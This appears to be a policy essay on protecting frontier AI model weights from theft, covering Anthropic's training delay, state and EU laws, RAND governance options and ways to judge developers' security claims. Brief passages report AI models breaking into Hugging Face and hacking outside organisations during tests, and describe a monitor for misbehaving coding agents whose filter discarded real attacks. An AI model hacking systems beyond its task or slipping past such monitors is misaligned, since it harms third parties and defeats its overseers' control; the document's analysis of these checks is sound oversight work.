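Amodei said no incident or credible worry about one had prompted the delay. He also thought the 18,000 issues were typical of what AI was finding across the industry. Nobody can tell from that number how exposed Anthropic was without knowing how many of the issues were serious and how many remain.

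### How much the delay was worth

Outsiders can't easily check that the delay happened. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The company had already disclosed the delay. In the filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. The post accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

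Despite the delay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the filing warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Investors didn't seem worried in November. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% on the day of the news, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

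The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

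Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on a model of how AI research speeds up that nobody has been able to test.

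The 2 to 3 days measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, which is a poor measure of how much safer the weights are. The important dates for security are when the new weights are created and when their defences start working. If the restricted clusters weren't ready until January, a run that began in November would have spent its first six weeks on less secure machines. Delaying the run removes that exposure, even if it hardly changes when the finished model arrives.

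OpenAI has paused work too, mainly because of how its models behaved. Hindustan Times reports that the company stopped some training earlier in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no comparable account of moving staff or delaying training for security.

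### Why a company may spend too little

A developer that counts only its own losses will turn down some security that is worth its price to society, because outsiders bear most of the harm from a stolen model. Competition makes this worse. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that spends six weeks on security loses half of that lead if its rivals keep working. If they all have to spend six weeks on security, the lead stays at three months and every model is better protected. Each company might prefer that outcome and still be unwilling to go first. Amodei warned in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

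Amodei thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The approach also seems less likely to work for security than for other good practices, because customers and recruits can rarely see how well a company guards its weights, and a researcher may well prefer the employer with fewer restrictions.

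American developers often say that going slower would help China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American developers. They do this by distilling American models, copying proven ideas, hiring the same data suppliers and, in some cases, stealing secrets. If American companies hold back new models, Chinese developers will have less to copy, so the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power or on AI-run research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

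Better security sets a developer back less against its rivals than the delay suggests, because it also slows the rivals who depend on copying it. If security prevented even a quarter of what Chinese developers gain by copying, they would fall nearly two months further behind, which is more than Anthropic's delay. This estimate is rough, and much of the copying relies on published papers and conversations that no security team could stop.

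### Company frameworks and the White House accord

The lightest remedy is for companies to promise stronger protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks of their own. These frameworks are useful because a company has to decide what it will do before it has a finished model waiting for release, and because outsiders can hold the company to what it promised.

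But the company that writes the framework also interprets it and can change it. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy Californian law while keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as its real plan. A company may have innocent reasons for this, since lawyers will be reluctant to make every ambition legally binding, but the version a state can enforce may be the weaker one. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

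On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and make sure that it doesn't hack into systems in unintended ways.
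2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

This structure is sensible and similar to the way companies check their accounts, but it is weaker than it sounds for three reasons. It has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose a lenient auditor or method. Its four layers cover what models can do and how they behave, so a company could comply with all of them and still have poor protection against theft.

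The list of signatories is also short. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended without signing. Microsoft and Amazon run many of the data centres that hold other developers' models.

Outside evaluators already work inside some companies. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published findings, saying competitors could use it. Without a law requiring access, evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them. Security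 auditors would face such limits more often, because a full account of a company's weaknesses would also help a thief.

### What liability can do

Under ordinary tort law, a company that carelessly causes harm may have to pay for it. Amodei wants this to keep applying to AI companies and opposes any rule that would protect them from lawsuits if they obey a safety law. He also thinks liability alone isn't enough, and thezvi agrees.

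Liability is attractive because it makes companies pay for harm to outsiders without requiring a regulator to write detailed rules. It suits some kinds of misuse fairly well, because the developer has records of what the model did. It is much harder to apply to theft, because the victim of an attack would have to find out that the attacker used a stolen model, identify its developer, show that the developer had been careless, and persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a crime someone else committed.

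Suppose a stolen model causes $10 billion of damage. If investigators have a one in five chance of tracing the attack to that model, and a court then has a one in four chance of holding the developer responsible, the developer's expected liability is $500 million, or 5% of the harm. Tracing the attack would be even less likely if a state used the model in secret. Damages might also exceed what a small developer could pay, and they would come years after the decision about security. Insurers could help by charging careless companies higher annual premiums, but they would need a reliable way to judge a developer's security.

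### The law on weights and incidents

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws rather than relying only on voluntary promises. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it that year, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

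| | Protecting the weights | Reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
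| EU code of practice | Signatories must say which attackers they defend against, including insiders and outside attackers not working for a state | 5 days for a serious security breach, including exfiltration of weights | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three requires a specific level of security like RAND's SL3. In California, a developer must describe its protections and follow that description, but the protections can be modest. The rule covers unreleased weights, so it applies less to models that companies already sell.

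The definition of a reportable incident matters just as much. Under SB 53, theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state copied a model and studied it quietly without hurting anyone, the developer might never have to tell California. The European code is much better on this point because it requires developers to report exfiltration whatever the thief does next, though a five-day deadline helps only if the developer notices the theft.

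A company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a European fine of up to $300 million, while California's $1 million penalty is less than the cost of moving ten engineers to security for a year at the rate assumed above. California's law therefore relies mostly on publicity and on a company's wish not to be caught lying.

The United States has no federal law that sets security requirements for model weights. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one. According to The Decoder, developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. They would have to meet security requirements for weights and infrastructure, and could face civil penalties for false statements. Within six months they would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The agency would use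 a system to rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

Amodei's November proposals go further by requiring companies to assess the risks, including security risks, before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model, and a regulator could block its training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. The power to block training is important for preventing theft because a model's weights can be stolen even if it is never released.

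The main dispute in Congress is over preemption, or whether a federal law should stop states from passing their own. Amodei argued in June that Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and only on the safety questions it covers. In November he wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if Congress set a weak one, California could no longer pass a stronger one.

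Anthropic, the large developer proposing these rules, can afford evaluators and secure clusters more easily than a new competitor can. A law that applied only to developers above a certain revenue or amount of computing would reduce this disadvantage for new competitors, and California's law already works that way.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, looked at seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The study found that such a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check that companies meet them, and consequences for those that don't. Where one of these was weak, companies left more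 security gaps.

From these cases the study derives four options for AI. Its ratings are the researchers' judgements and not measurements.

| Approach | Who has to comply | What happens to those who fail | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | Penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High | High |
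| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | They lose the authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | Developers that choose to join | They lose the certificate, and the public is told | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Nothing | Low | Low |

The White House accord belongs near the bottom of this table, though it also includes the outside auditing found in the certification option. The researchers expect only the first option to do much against states, since a voluntary scheme that demanded SL4 would drive companies away. They conclude that the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI could become. Someone who expects catastrophic harm should favour enforced standards, while someone who expects less harm could reasonably prefer a lighter scheme that puts less pressure on small firms.

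Enforced standards for preventing theft by criminals and insiders seem justified now. The SL3 measures are known and affordable, they protect people outside the company, and a common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Requiring SL5 would be premature, but a law could require the slow preparatory work for it.

### What governments can supply

Rules don't give a company the means to resist an intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues identify several kinds of help a government could offer, including shared standards, intelligence, tests by government hackers and access to official vetting. A government can also provide or certify secure sites, as the American nuclear laboratories already do for models on classified networks.

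| Help | What a company gains | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat information | Warnings about the techniques and suppliers that other states are using | Only cleared staff can read it, and they may be unable to tell engineers why a part has to go |
| Personnel vetting | Checks on finances and foreign contacts that a private firm can't make | Checks are slow, and many key engineers are foreign citizens |
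| Break-in tests | Testers who know how states attack | The government learns exactly where the company is weak |
| Secure sites | Guarded, shielded buildings that would take years to build | The government controls who gets in |

Sharing information is probably the best place to start. An agency can remove details that would reveal its sources and pass on only the instruction, for example to stop using a certain supplier's network cards. This costs little and doesn't change how researchers work. Companies would also have to report incidents quickly, because an agency that sees attacks on five developers can spot a campaign that each developer would mistake for an isolated attack.

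The British and American institutes mainly test models. The British government set up AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023 with an initial £100 million. AISI tests models before and after release, tries to break their safeguards and does its own research. CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, tests American and foreign models, helps write voluntary standards and is the industry's main point of contact in government. Neither institute can inspect a developer's security without permission or order the developer to improve it.

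CAISI also has little money. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts its funding at $10 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, while Anthropic alone moved about 150 engineers in April. The strongest option in the RAND study would need a new institute within the same department to review security plans, inspect buildings, read quarterly risk reports and arrange break-in tests at every high-risk developer. For that, Congress would have to fund a much larger staff, at salaries that could compete with those at the companies they inspect.

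Developers understand their own systems and can fix them fastest, so they should pay for ordinary protection and for most of SL3. A public subsidy for basic measures such as access control would mostly save rich companies money. Governments know more about other states and have powers that companies lack, so they should supply intelligence and vetting and pay for some of the protection that benefits everyone.

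### The risk of state control

A government that vets a developer's staff, knows its weaknesses and guards its buildings also gains power over it. This objection is serious because American officials have already used their power over AI companies for other purposes. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some of the guardrails on its models. When the company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The label is meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems, but here it served as a penalty in a dispute over how the military could use a model.

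Authorisation for federal use, the second option in the RAND study, burdens companies less than a general law would, but its particular weakness is that it gives officials a way to threaten a company's government business. If the same department buys a model and certifies its security, the company may wonder whether a failed inspection is really about security.

The order of 12 June, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, raised a similar worry about power without a clear process. Dozens of security executives signed a letter, organised by Facebook's former head of security Alex Stamos, saying that the ability that had alarmed the government was normal in any model that can write secure code (Fortune, 2026). The order also took the models away from defenders, who were using them to find flaws in their own programs.

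Amodei wants a regulator that can block models, but only through a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too young. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than let companies weigh the risks of their own products. Published reasons, deadlines and a right to appeal in court wouldn't settle the scientific disputes, but they would make it harder to use a security power as a punishment.

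Keeping these roles separate would also help. An agency can share intelligence and vet staff without having the power to block a release, and the regulator can check security without access to the weights. Break-in testers can report to the company first and give the regulator only a list of serious problems the company hasn't fixed. On a government site, the developer could keep the encryption keys so that officials who control the building can't run the model on their own.

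These arrangements wouldn't stop a government determined to take a model, but such a government could send police to the data centre or use emergency powers whether or not it had helped to guard the building. Refusing all government help would leave the developer more exposed to foreign states without protecting it much at home. The more realistic danger is that a company gradually comes to depend on vetting, intelligence and contracts that officials can withdraw. A developer can limit this dependence by starting with help it could replace, such as warnings and occasional tests, before accepting irreplaceable help, such as a site that only the government can open.

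## Judging whether a developer's security is good enough

A regulator, board member or investor who asks whether a model is secure usually gets the first answer from the company that built it. A good way to judge that answer is to ask how easily a company with poor security could have given it. Such a company could easily write a reassuring statement, but it would struggle to produce an honest report from a skilled team that spent months trying and failing to steal its weights.

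### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement | What the company is willing to say in public | Whatever the company left out or doesn't know |
| A certificate | An outside auditor found a working security programme | Systems outside the certificate's scope, and attackers the standard wasn't written for |
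| An audit against named controls | Each control on a list exists and worked when the auditor checked | Weaknesses that no control on the list covers |
| A red-team exercise with stated access and budget | What a team of known skill could do in a known time | Routes that the contract excluded, and attackers with more time |
| A record of detected attacks, checked with planted ones | How the defences cope with real attackers, and how quickly staff notice | Attackers who hide better than the planted ones |

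A developer's statements about its security are more useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. "A second employee must approve access to the weights" is more useful than "security is a priority" because a single case of unapproved access would disprove it.

Certificates mostly cover ordinary business security. Anthropic writes in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it has tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than passing an audit against them. A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers managing information security, and ISO 42001 covers managing AI. Corporate customers often ask for such documents, but the standards weren't written to stop an intelligence service from stealing model weights.

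An audit against RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would be much more informative, provided the auditor lists the failures. A developer could score 95% and still have an open route out of the network.

The value of a red-team exercise depends on its terms. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 had three weeks. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten professionals for several months. If that means four months, it comes to about 170 person-weeks, so the METR exercise was less than 2% of that effort. Anthropic reported that none of the new weaknesses was as severe as those it already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then realised it meant the company was operating with worse weaknesses than the ones the tester found.

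A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a developer's security is good. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, five independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20. Even 30 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%. It is more useful to know how far each attempt got before somebody noticed.

If a company has detected no attacks, either none happened or its staff missed them. To estimate how many attacks staff miss, the company should have testers stage some. Suppose staff catch 16 of 20 staged attacks in a year, and also catch eight real ones. If real attacks are as easy to spot as staged ones, there were about ten, and staff missed about two. They probably missed more than that, because the most skilled attackers are the hardest to notice.

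The test also has to cover every step between the attack and the person who responds. In Anthropic's February figures, the monitor that watches its AI coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks by a misbehaving model in one test. But in daily use the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, so another model filtered them before a researcher looked at any. Anthropic had not tested that filter, so the 91% did not show how many attacks would reach a researcher. By August Anthropic had tested it, and thezvi notes that the filter cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases threw away most of the real attacks.

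A record also needs a stated scope. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests, Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully said which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered. Nor had it said whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it found were the only ones. thezvi takes 141,006 to be the number of times a model had open internet access. An outsider can't work out how often such access led to an attack without knowing which description is right.

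### The ratings reported in December 2026

The only known ratings of leading developers on RAND's scale come from a Financial Times report on 4 December 2026. It cited security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and said it could not verify them.

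Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, was slightly harsher. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as saying that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what defending against a state like China would require. Rosen thinks stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. She thinks the companies would also need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

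Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that protecting them against states needed more investment, and that the work required cooperation with government. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a spokesperson also pointed to the training delay, staff moves and computing restrictions that Amodei had announced in November. According to Protothema, OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

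The rating is hard to use because nobody has published the assessments. Readers don't know who carried them out, when, or on which systems. The assessors may have attacked the companies' defences or only read their documents. They may have used RAND's 2024 benchmark or its more detailed list from August 2026. "Just below" could mean that a company lacks paperwork for a few controls, or that it has no working programme against insider threats. The two anonymous sources may also have had reasons to want the story published.

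Even so, the rating is believable, because Anthropic has publicly admitted that its protections don't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, which on a strict reading puts its security below SL3.

A regulator could reasonably demand a proper audit based on this report, but an investor couldn't use it to rank the two companies or tell whether either is improving. A low rating doesn't mean that a theft has happened, and ynet points out that the story contains no evidence of one. The reported ratings also leave out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

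### What the companies admit

Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 are unusually clear about which attackers the company does not claim to stop. In February it excluded three groups from the attackers that its ASL-3 protections, the stronger of its two current sets, are meant to stop:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten other groups with resources or backing like a state's
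- sophisticated insiders

Defending against the most capable of these, it wrote, would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

The August report keeps the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company gives three reasons to expect security to get harder. It keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so they attract better attackers. As it closes off other ways to exploit its models, such as fraudulent accounts and distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

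Anthropic's February and August reports list the same ten main controls. Those controls could have improved without changing the list, so the list doesn't show whether the hardening effort that began in April worked. The August report also disclosed less about the controls' limits. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on one of the ten. In August, it removed caveats on six without identifying them.

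Meanwhile, the models became more valuable to thieves. The August report disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. thezvi objects that Anthropic still protects it only to the ASL-3 standard, even though its theft would be extremely bad.

Anthropic has also set a security target for July 2027, but it will be hard for outsiders to check. The Frontier Safety Roadmap says Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and parts of the public version are redacted. A majority is an odd target because the same document describes security as a matter of the weakest link. If the list had 20 items and Anthropic completed 16, a thief could still exploit any of the four remaining gaps. Anthropic also warns that it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. No company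 could honestly do so, but it means Anthropic is promising effort rather than results.

Some redactions are reasonable, but Anthropic shares the full roadmap with every full-time employee, so a state with one recruit inside the company could probably read it. The redactions then mainly hide the details from the public and from less capable attackers.

An independent reviewer who reads the full text can solve much of this problem. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The Trust hadn't requested one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

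The security appendix needs the same kind of review that METR gave the February report's section on automated research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers state which models their conclusions cover and say they had no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. They also publish their disagreement with Anthropic's argument, which they say doesn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

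Other developers mostly publish plans. At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe what a developer intends to do as its models improve, so they are weak evidence about its current defences. OpenAI mentioned layers of protection in its reply to the Financial Times, but didn't say which attackers those layers should or shouldn't stop. OpenAI has been much more candid about the Hugging Face break-in than Google was about its own test incidents.

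An investor who marks Anthropic down for admitting that a state could steal its weights, but assumes the best about a company that hasn't addressed the question, gives every developer a reason to say less. It makes more sense to rate a company that gives no answer below one that admits a weakness.

### The dispute over who is an insider

Even a detailed promise can fail if people disagree about what one word means. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access to "systems that process model weights".

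Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was probably breaking this promise. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared. The argument goes like this:

1. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are only as safe as those companies keep them.
2. A senior executive at one of them could give a team of corporate spies almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
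3. Anthropic probably couldn't stop such a team.
4. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at Anthropic's own suppliers.

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the next year. But Anthropic had promised to withstand certain kinds of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try.

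Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Habryka asked whether the protections would hold even if a provider's executives backed the theft. Clinton then pointed out that the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. He considered anyone with authorised access an insider, whoever employed them, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support this.

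Habryka replied that he had asked somewhere between five and 15 people, and none of them read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to the systems that process the weights, and a technician can have access to a machine without permission to open the files on it. Karnofsky acknowledged that he didn't know why the policy used that wording.

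Habryka has the better reading of the text. Few people would call an Amazon executive an Anthropic insider, and doing so would mean the promise covered much less corporate espionage. It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the promise. Karnofsky later said that the policy did cover cloud staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether such a person could get a usable copy of the weights off the machine. Habryka thought so but hadn't tested it, and Clinton said he couldn't discuss particular partners. An outside red team that started with a data-centre technician's access could have answered that question for both of them.

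Clearer wording could have prevented the argument over definitions, for example:

An insider is anyone Anthropic has authorised to read or move model weights, regardless of who employs them. Anthropic aims to stop theft by anyone else, including cloud staff with physical or administrator access to the machines. It does not aim to stop theft that a cloud provider's executives have approved.

The promise would have been easier to judge if the company had said how many people were in each group, because readers would then have known how many people Anthropic meant to protect against.

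Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer next version, but the February 2026 report keeps the phrase about systems that process weights. In it, Anthropic still says it protects against corporate espionage and lists its main models as running on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so the question remains open. Anthropic has also dropped the policy's lists of required controls, which it found too rigid. Karnofsky had reached a similar view during the dispute, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter. That is a fair point, but dropping the lists leaves outsiders with fewer promises to check. A company that wants more freedom over its methods should publish more about its results, such as how many planted attacks its staff caught.

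### Questions for any developer

A developer can rehearse answers to any list of questions, so whoever asks should also request the document that supports each answer. A board member can insist on seeing the full version. A regulator may have the legal power to demand it. An investor can ask the developer to repeat its answer in a filing, where it would be liable if the answer were false.

| Question | An answer that should reassure | An answer that should worry |
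|---|---|---|
| Which attackers could probably steal your best model today? | Named groups, with a date for the next improvement against each | "We use several layers of protection" |
| Who counts as an insider, and how many are there? | A recent count that includes cloud staff and contractors | A count of employees only, or no count |
| How many copies of the weights exist, and who runs the machines they are on? | A register that matches a scan done this month | "They are all on secure servers" |
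| Which controls in RAND's SL3 list do you fail? | A short list, with a person and a deadline for each item | "We are broadly aligned with it" |
| Who last tried to steal the weights for you, and on what terms? | An outside team that had months, inside help and permission to go through suppliers | A short test of the public website |
| What did that team achieve, and has anyone tried again since? | "They reached the store in nine days. We fixed the route, and the same team failed last month" | "They found nothing", from someone who can't say what the contract excluded |
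| What share of planted attacks do your staff catch, and how soon? | Separate figures for each route, including the misses | "We had no serious alerts this year" |
| Who discovered your last serious incident? | The company's own staff, within hours | A contractor, customer or journalist, weeks later |
| Who outside the company has read the unredacted security report? | A reviewer whom management didn't choose and who may publish disagreements | Nobody, "for security reasons" |
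| What security failure would make you delay a model? | A written condition, and a case where the company met it and waited | "We would look at all the circumstances" |
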